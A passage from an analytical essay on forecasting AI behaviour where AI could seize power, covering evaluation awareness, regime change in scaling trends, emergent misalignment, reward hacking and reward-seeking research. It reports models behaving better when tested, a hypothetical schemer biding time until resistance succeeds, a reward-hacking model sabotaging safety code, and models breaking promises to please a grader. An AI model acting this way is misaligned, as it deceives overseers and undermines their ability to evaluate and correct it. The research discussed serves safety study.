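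Steering experiments may therefore overstate how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models frame tests in different ways and that these framings affect behaviour differently, so a single rate of suppressed awareness can be misleading.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference in behaviour directly, whatever causes it. Their *evaluation differential* is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus the rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the safety requirement is at most 10 per cent. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, which exceeds the limit. More tests of the same kind would only make the 5 per cent estimate more precise. Developers can estimate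 the differential for ordinary tasks by making tests look more like real use, but not for a real chance to seize power, because they would have to measure behaviour in the critical regime itself.

Developers react to tests as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that a test score reliably estimates performance on new cases only under certain conditions. One is that the test data are independent of the model, and developers break this condition if they train on the test or repeatedly adjust a model to improve its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that developers may have done something similar with Arena, a popular public ranking of chatbots, by fitting models to its peculiarities instead of improving them generally. Training can also unintentionally affect a model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues compared successive versions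 of the open model OLMo 3 and found that it mentioned tests substantially more often after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Forecasts also change what people do. A warning that the next model will be dangerous may lead its developer to delay release, and the danger may then never appear. Climate forecasts similarly influence emissions, so climate scientists predict the warming that would follow from each of several emission paths. An AI forecaster could likewise predict how a given model would behave under a given set of safeguards. This accounts for how the developer reacts to the forecast, but not for how the model reacts to it.

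### What stays fixed

There is also a good case for treating AI like physics. Once training ends, a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so taking a test does not alter the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues write a model as π(y | x, c), a fixed rule that gives the probability of each response y to a task x in a context c. Evaluation awareness then means that the response depends on c, in principle much as a metal's strength depends on temperature.

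Researchers can return a model to exactly the same state and repeat a task with some of the clues removed. Lucas could not do this with firms, which would remember the last tax credit. If a system keeps notes between tasks, its developers have to restore those too, but that is still much easier than rerunning an economy.

Some aggregate quantities are regular as well. Pretraining loss follows scaling laws, and Feng and colleagues cite work showing that even a reactive property, the ability to distinguish tests from real use, strengthens predictably with model size.

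These points are compatible with the evidence of reactivity because the two concern different levels of description. A single set of weights is a fixed function, so a new oversight policy does not change it, whereas a new tax policy leads firms to revise their plans. But the function may already include responses to incentives. If a model behaves well when its input suggests that misbehaviour would be caught, then a change in oversight can, even with the weights fixed, make a correlation between its tasks and good behaviour fail as badly as the tax estimate did.

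The comparison with economics is even closer over several generations of models, because developers change their training in response to earlier tests, and the next model is a different function. Scaling laws can describe the average error across these generations, but they don't determine what any one model would do in a rare situation. Since predictions about the critical regime are mostly about propensity, economics seems a better guide than physics to what can go wrong.

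### Predicting a more intelligent system

Some people think prediction faces a more basic obstacle, which is that a system would not seem very intelligent if a simple procedure could predict everything it would do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, try to turn this intuition into an argument that nobody can predict whether a highly intelligent system will be safe.

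Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first consider a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) based on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No procedure can do this. An AI system could be built to run whatever program it receives and start hurting people if the program stops. A procedure that could judge the safety of every possible system would therefore have to solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a universal test for whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. Developers need to predict only particular systems.

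Their own argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's deliberation would lead to harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn the result in advance, which contradicts the premise. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

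This does not rule out a prediction procedure that takes more computation than the deliberation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an observer who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The premise also looks doubtful for broad outcomes. The person may not know which dish they will choose but can be quite sure that they won't decide to poison the guests. Certainty is also a higher standard than earthquake or waste-repository forecasters meet, since they give probabilities.

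A common reply to the general worry is that a chess novice can confidently predict that a much stronger program will win, because a great many sequences of moves lead to that result. The novice can do this without predicting the program's moves, which would require being able to play as well as the program does.

"It will not cause a catastrophe" is also a coarse prediction, since it covers a huge number of possible actions. But the chess prediction relies on knowing what the program is aiming for. Its developers trained it to win, and it has won many games under the same rules. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who discuss the Go-playing program AlphaGo, object that a general AI system's aim is in doubt. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. Its success there would not show whether it had learned to find the square or to like red. If it had learned to like red, it could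 start painting the ground once it had access to paint.

Predictions about propensity also leave less room for exceptions than predictions about capability. A chess program that wins 999 games in 1,000 is a safe bet in the next game, but a system that declines 999 of 1,000 opportunities to cause a catastrophe is not safe. If a system far more capable than its overseers did work against them, the chess analogy would suggest that they should expect to lose, even if they could not say how. The analogy supports predictions about capability much better than predictions about propensity.

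Some coarse predictions do not require knowing a system's aims. A chess program whose only output is a move on a board will not empty a bank account. The same reasoning can apply to a more capable system whose actions are tightly restricted, but it weakens as developers give AI agents access to the internet, other software and money.

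## When a change of regime breaks a trend

Every extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the past pattern will keep producing it. A *regime change* is a shift in conditions after which a different mechanism governs behaviour, so the earlier trend no longer holds. For example, a pan of water on a steady flame warms at a fairly even rate until it reaches 100°C. Then it stops warming, because the heat goes into making steam. Someone who knew nothing about boiling could not work out from the first few minutes of readings at what temperature the warming would stop.

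A graph can bend unexpectedly for reasons other than a change of regime. The scoring rule may make a smooth change look sudden, as when a student who gains one mark a week goes from failing to passing. A trend's rate may change while its cause stays the same, as when a factory adds a night shift. Or forecasters may have left out a mechanism that was always present but becomes important only in new conditions.

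The remedies differ. A finer scoring rule would have shown that the student was getting close to a pass, and knowing about the factory's hiring would have improved a forecast of its output. But more data from the old conditions will not reveal a missing mechanism if its effect there was too small to notice.

### The lithium at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of roughly 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, one of whom died that September.

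The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when it absorbs a neutron and releases tritium, another form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as nearly inert. But a neutron with more than about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy can break lithium-7 apart, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to react again. Fusing deuterium with tritium produces neutrons of about 14 million electronvolts. The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra tritium, which led to more fusion and more fast neutrons that split the uranium around the fuel.

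The prediction failed because the designers had left out a reaction, not because any law of physics had changed. Their stated range covered only their doubts about the reactions they had included. The earlier successful full-scale US test, of the hydrogen device Ivy Mike in 1952, had not revealed the omission because the device used liquid deuterium and no lithium fuel. Physicists could have measured the missing reaction beforehand by firing fast neutrons at a lithium sample in a laboratory, if they had realised that it mattered.

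### The dispute over emergent abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, AI researchers had their own argument about sudden changes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then accuracy rose steeply. If dangerous abilities arrived in the same way, testing one model would reveal little about the next, larger one.

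Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules produced most of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two rules that gave no credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the improvement was much smoother. They also chose scoring rules harsh enough to make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains.

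Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, and that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. In the table below, *p* rises in increments of five percentage points.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 9.5% | 0.0008% |
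| 84% | 17.5% | 0.016% |
| 89% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| 94% | 53.9% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |

On a test of 200 fifty-step tasks, the first two models would almost certainly solve none, the third perhaps one, the fourth about nine and the fifth about 121. This would look like a sudden leap if only completed tasks were counted, but an evaluator who had recorded the individual steps could have calculated it in advance. Real errors are not independent, and a model that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula suggests.

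The jump in completed tasks still matters if the fifty steps make up a break-in to a computer network, because only a completed attack harms the victim. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that researchers could foresee some of these jumps by using a finer-grained measure, but the jumps are still real.

Later work made model size less central to the dispute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss rather than size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well despite differences in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task makes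 the ability appear in weaker models. By tracking how far this training shifted the jump in performance, they could in some cases predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Harsh scoring explains many of the original examples, but not all. Researchers can sometimes predict a jump a short distance ahead if they already know which task to watch.

### Grokking and emergent misalignment

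Other breaks happen during training. Alethea Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. On one task, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but hardly any new examples right for the first 100,000. Its accuracy on new examples then rose to nearly 100 per cent by about a million steps. Anyone who had stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise the examples it was trained on.

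In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network operated. It had learned to add numbers by treating them as angles and rotating around a circle. This procedure developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the weights that stored memorised answers. The mechanism did change, but more slowly than accuracy did. Nanda and colleagues could follow the change because they had first analysed the finished network and knew which procedure to look for.

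Propensities can also change abruptly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code for a security class. Whether the change spread beyond programming therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

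Follow-up work made it less likely that the effect was specific to code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also found an abrupt change partway through training, both in the weights and in behaviour.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied conditions closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. As the model began to cheat, its scores on tests of other misconduct worsened. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.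 Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misconduct, although the model still cheated.

A developer who extrapolated from the earlier good behaviour of any of these models would have been wrong, and could not have learned this from the models' programming scores. Researchers found the change with ordinary tests once they asked the right questions, but they would not be able to do this in the critical regime.

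### The 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining loss should be one of the easier quantities to predict, because scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, relate it to a model's size, data and computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to argue that developers should use loss to set shared safety limits.

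METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a sharp break in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between about four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

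虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports loss levels from Pachocki's post. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and at about 0.76 OpenAI's models began producing one original result after another on open mathematical problems. A forecast based on the rate before the break would have allowed nearly seven years for that fall of 0.15, but at the new rate it takes less than one. Pachocki suggests that abilities may change abruptly again at 0.68 to 0.70. Yudkowsky responded, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

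Part of the break could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into the units a model predicts. If the new units are longer, each is harder to predict, and a loss that isn't corrected for this would look too high from GPT-4o onwards. That would make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards.

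A second possibility is that delayed progress arrived all at once. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research along with computing power it had been unable to use. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from about March 2026, as "two years' worth of research that is coming to fruition" (quoted by the podcast CoRecursive). gw does not claim this is definitely the explanation but thinks METR should have treated it as the leading hypothesis.

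AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI reports that its coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research.

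These explanations lead to different forecasts. A backlog runs out, so the loss should return to a slower decline, whereas research that feeds on its own results could keep the decline steep or make it steeper. Less than a year of data after the break is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits a backlog peculiar to OpenAI, though a smaller speed-up at both companies could also have a shared cause.

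### Why other measures did not break in 2026

If loss tracks intelligence even partly, a break in loss should show up in what models can do. Two broad measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's own index, show no such break at that time. In a note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers offer a possible reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. Gains of the second kind can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Because models can write at length when they are scored on either index, both indices combine the two kinds of progress. The balance between the two kinds has shifted over time at OpenAI.

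The years before 2026 fit this account. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their loss changed little. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on ECI with almost no change in loss.

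The capability measures also broke from their trends, but earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration on ECI to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's *time horizon* to October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such accelerations were real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

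Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate because several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

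An industry-wide curve can also hide breaks that occur at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year but a similar doubling of pace in late 2025. On this reading, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, which would weaken METR's inference that AI research assistants caused most of its speed-up.

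### Power as a change of regime

All these trends concern capability, but gaining a capability may itself be a regime change for a model's propensities. A scheming model behaves well while resistance would fail, but the same aims give it reason to resist once resistance could succeed.

The mechanism behind the change would have been in the model from the start, though from outside it would look new. The lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo device was similarly present all along but had little effect until fast neutrons struck it. A longer record of good behaviour would not reveal the aims behind that behaviour.

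Dispositions may still carry over. If a model doesn't estimate its chances of getting away with harm before declining to cause it, greater power would give it no new reason to act differently. Emergent misalignment offers some support, because it shows that training on a narrow task can shape conduct very broadly, and good conduct might spread in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that narrow training had corrupted.

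Yet the same line of research includes behaviour that did not carry over to new conditions. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions too, but only when they contained the phrase, and otherwise seemed normal. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training on conversations repaired their model's behaviour in conversation but left much of the misconduct in tasks where it acted on its own. Moving from conversation to such tasks is a small change compared with gaining a chance to seize power.

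Simulations with higher apparent stakes can test the reply in part, but only over the range of opportunities that the model believes are real.

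## Whether a theory of deep learning could supply the laws

Predictions about opportunities that no simulation can make believable would have to rest on theory. In April 2026 Simon and thirteen colleagues, most of them at universities, argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to appear. They call it *learning mechanics*, after the branch of physics that deals with forces and motion. In this analogy, a network's weights correspond to an object's position, and the gradient that changes them corresponds to a force. They want the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and be explicit about where it stops working.

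### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, without the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks their flexibility. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network, given suitable starting weights, learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. In a two-layer network, *u*, the amount learned of a pattern of strength *s*, follows the equation du/dt = 2u(s − u). Learning is slow while *u* is close to zero, then speeds up, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at 0.001, the network takes until time 1.0 to learn half of a pattern of strength 4, and until time 3.5 to learn half of a pattern of strength 1. Its error falls in sudden steps, and anyone who has measured the strengths can calculate when each step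 will come. Nobody has an equation like this for emergent misalignment, which can also set in abruptly.

A second approach is to study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. Theorists can describe these neurons collectively, as the gas laws describe molecules. They found that such networks learn in one of two ways. In "lazy" learning, the weights barely move, and many tiny changes add up to a new output. In "rich" learning, the neurons reorganise around features of the data. The same split appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the error still falls but the weights hardly move.

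This work on infinite width has helped developers choose *hyperparameters*, the settings of a training run. One of these is the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. With ordinary methods, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is too high for a large one. The theory gives rules, known as μP, for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width so that wide networks keep learning features. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this extrapolation works so well at the widths developers use.

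Different networks also turn out to be surprisingly similar. When researchers trained image generators with different internal designs and started them from the same random noise, the generators produced nearly identical pictures. Such similarities would let a theory developed for one model apply to others. However, how similar two networks' internal representations look depends heavily on the measure researchers use.

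The remaining evidence consists of simple empirical laws. Two of them deserve a full description because one is better understood than the other.

### Scaling laws

The simplest scaling law relates a model's loss L to its number of weights N:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

Here N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.076 and N₀ at about 8.8 × 10¹³ for language models with ample data and computing power. For a model with a billion weights, N₀/N is 88,000, and 88,000 to the power 0.076 gives a loss of about 2.38. This means the model is about as uncertain of the next fragment of text as someone guessing among 11 equally likely options. For ten billion weights the loss is about 1.99, equivalent to about seven options. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 16 per cent. Similar formulas relate the loss to the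 amount of data and computing power.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a loss close to zero, and text is not perfectly predictable. Later versions add a constant for the error that no model could remove.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines α. Some explanations appeal to the structure of the data, such as its effective number of dimensions, while others also involve the network's design and training method. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before anyone has measured them. Scaling laws therefore summarise past behaviour and do not meet the requirement that a law be established independently of the system it predicts. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, nobody could calculate from theory whether α should have changed.

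### The edge of stability

The second law concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss along any one direction is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, and each training step moves the network downhill by the slope times a fixed learning rate, η. One step therefore takes the network from x to x − ηax, which equals (1 − ηa)x. The network gets closer to the bottom only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be less than 2/η.

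With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the network lands on the opposite side of the valley, half as far from the bottom. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the network lands further up the opposite side every time.

In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature in any direction usually rises to about 2/η and then stays there. The simple calculation suggests that training should go out of control beyond that point, but it leaves out that real valleys get wider and narrower along their length. Jumping from side to side raises the loss more where the valley is narrow, so over many jumps the weights drift towards wider parts, where the curvature is lower. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the jumps die down and the curvature can rise again. Damian and colleagues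 worked out this self-correction in 2022, and later calculations of the average path of the weights closely match experiments.

The value 2/η comes from algebra instead of a fit to past runs, so this law is much closer to the laws physicists rely on. But nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Theorists also have not yet extended the full account to the methods developers normally use, which take a random sample of the data at each step and adapt the step size as they go.

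### Averages and conduct

Both laws describe broad properties of training. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics as a whole to focus on coarse statistics and to favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. But safety in the critical regime depends on what a particular model does in a few unusual situations. Suppose a model behaves disastrously in one situation in a million, and its loss there is 10 higher than a safe model's. Its average loss would be only 0.00001 higher. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year even during its slow period, so nobody would notice the difference.

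Even on ordinary tasks, pretraining loss does not determine what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure, so even a perfect scaling law for pretraining loss would not have predicted the 22-point difference. A theory that predicts behaviour will need to cover reinforcement learning as well.

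Some aspects of reinforcement learning look predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how the weights change in eight language models under seven training algorithms. A single direction of change accounts for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, and movement along it is close to linear. By extrapolating from early training, developers could finish up to 2.5 times faster and keep more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. This is a true forecast because it uses only early data, but it concerns how well a model reasons and not which actions it will take.

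### Why traits spread during training

Apollo Research moved from testing models for scheming to studying how scheming might arise. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

Biologists have a formula for a similar problem, the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning:

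ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, such as flattery, across a model's answers, and s is how much of the trait a given answer displays. ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, the covariance, is positive when training makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term accounts for any change in an answer's s after the step, which can happen when researchers measure the trait inside the network. It is zero for traits visible in the text.

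In a hypothetical model, 40 per cent of answers are flattering. The reward depends only on correctness, but the flattering answers happen to be correct more often. One round of training makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, so flattery rises to 48 per cent of answers. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.40, or 0.08, which equals the increase. Soubki and colleagues call this increase in an unrewarded trait *trait hitchhiking*.

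They tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights, which they trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then measured sycophancy by giving the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checking how much its answer changed when the hint changed. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured directly.

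The equation successfully accounts for a change that has already happened, because researchers need the model as it is after the training step to calculate ω. To forecast a change, they would need a way to work out ω beforehand from the rewards and the data. The equation also applies to whatever set of prompts the researchers choose, and they can estimate its terms only from answers the model gives. In their simulations, a trait that no available answer displayed could neither spread nor shrink. An estimate made on arithmetic questions provides no information about a trait that the model would display only when it had a chance to seize power.

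Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, deals more directly with misalignment. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports experiments that support the decomposition across several training set-ups and models. If developers knew which pressure was making a bad trait more common, they could change that part of the training instead of penalising the trait itself.

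The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training attempts equally among ten tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be rewarded in at most 100 attempts, whereas the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it can be rewarded in all 1,000. With 100 tasks, the limit for each trick falls to ten, while the limit for the general strategy stays at 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The amount of variety needed follows a power law. The toy model shows only how the prediction could hold for large models, not that it does. It matters a great deal whether it does,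 because more varied training makes models more generally useful, which gives developers good reason to pursue it.

### The reward-seeking experiment

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and one whose goal is to help its user behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on those beliefs. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about this and answers 4.

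Models can discount claims in a prompt, so the researchers instilled the beliefs through further training on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They made two copies of each model. For the first copy, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers a longer way. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate of using the compact form minus the second copy's rate. If those rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed its developer's preference would have a negative gap.

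The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. The effect extended to honesty in a test where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

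Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. They also trained three models, each to defer to a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

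These results support the claims that the method detects dispositions researchers have deliberately created and that reward-seeking grew during one training run. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow in future models as companies do more reinforcement learning, but no one can test this until those models exist. Of the work discussed here, theirs comes closest to what Lucas thought economists needed, because it examines what a system is trying to achieve and what it believes.

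However, the definition of reward-seeking misses a distinction that is essential for the critical regime. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek it to avoid modification and gain influence later. These motives could lead to very different behaviour once the grader no longer had any power over the model, and Højmark and colleagues warn that even a model trained with a perfect grader could behave badly then. Researchers could use invented documents to try to convince a model that nobody was grading it any more. The results would be informative only if the model believed the documents, and a more capable model might not.

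### Objections to the programme

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible or worth pursuing, partly because people have been looking for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent and offer many new phenomena to explain, that far more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. This is a good answer to someone who thinks a theory is impossible, but it is less helpful to a developer who must soon make a decision about a dangerous model. Simon and colleagues hope to settle ten open problems within the next decade, including the prediction of scaling exponents, but none of the ten is about predicting how a model will behave.

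Another objection is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that reaching language models will take a long time, but point out that partial theories are already useful, as the rules for choosing learning rates show. A partial theory is enough for choosing a learning rate because developers can train the large model and see whether the rate works. In the critical regime they cannot check the result first, so they would need to know that nothing the theory omits could change it. The lithium reaction missed at Castle Bravo shows how hard that is to know.

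Some sceptics think researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. The reply is that learning mechanics must include both. A good account of data would help explain which habits a model picks up from its training. Predicting behaviour in the critical regime, which the data do not contain, would also require an account of how those habits extend to new situations.

AI might also work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do so alone, and expect human experts to stay involved. This looks less likely now that OpenAI's models are producing original results on open mathematical problems. Their stronger argument is that human overseers will need a theory they can understand, unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves. Understanding the theory would be especially important if it came from the same kind of system whose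 behaviour it was meant to predict.

The most serious objection here is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to reveal how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues answer that people can study deep learning at several levels, much as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. They compare learning mechanics to physics and place it furthest from psychology, the level that covers a model's goals and personality. The reply is reasonable, but it means that learning mechanics could not predict behaviour in the critical regime on its own. They expect the connection between these levels to come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, which they compare to biology.

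## Whether interpretability could supply the laws

Interpretability could help predict behaviour in the critical regime only if something researchers see inside a model in safe conditions reliably indicates how it will behave in other conditions. Most interpretability results describe a mechanism inside a network or show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, but extrapolation needs a prediction about inputs that nobody has yet given the model.

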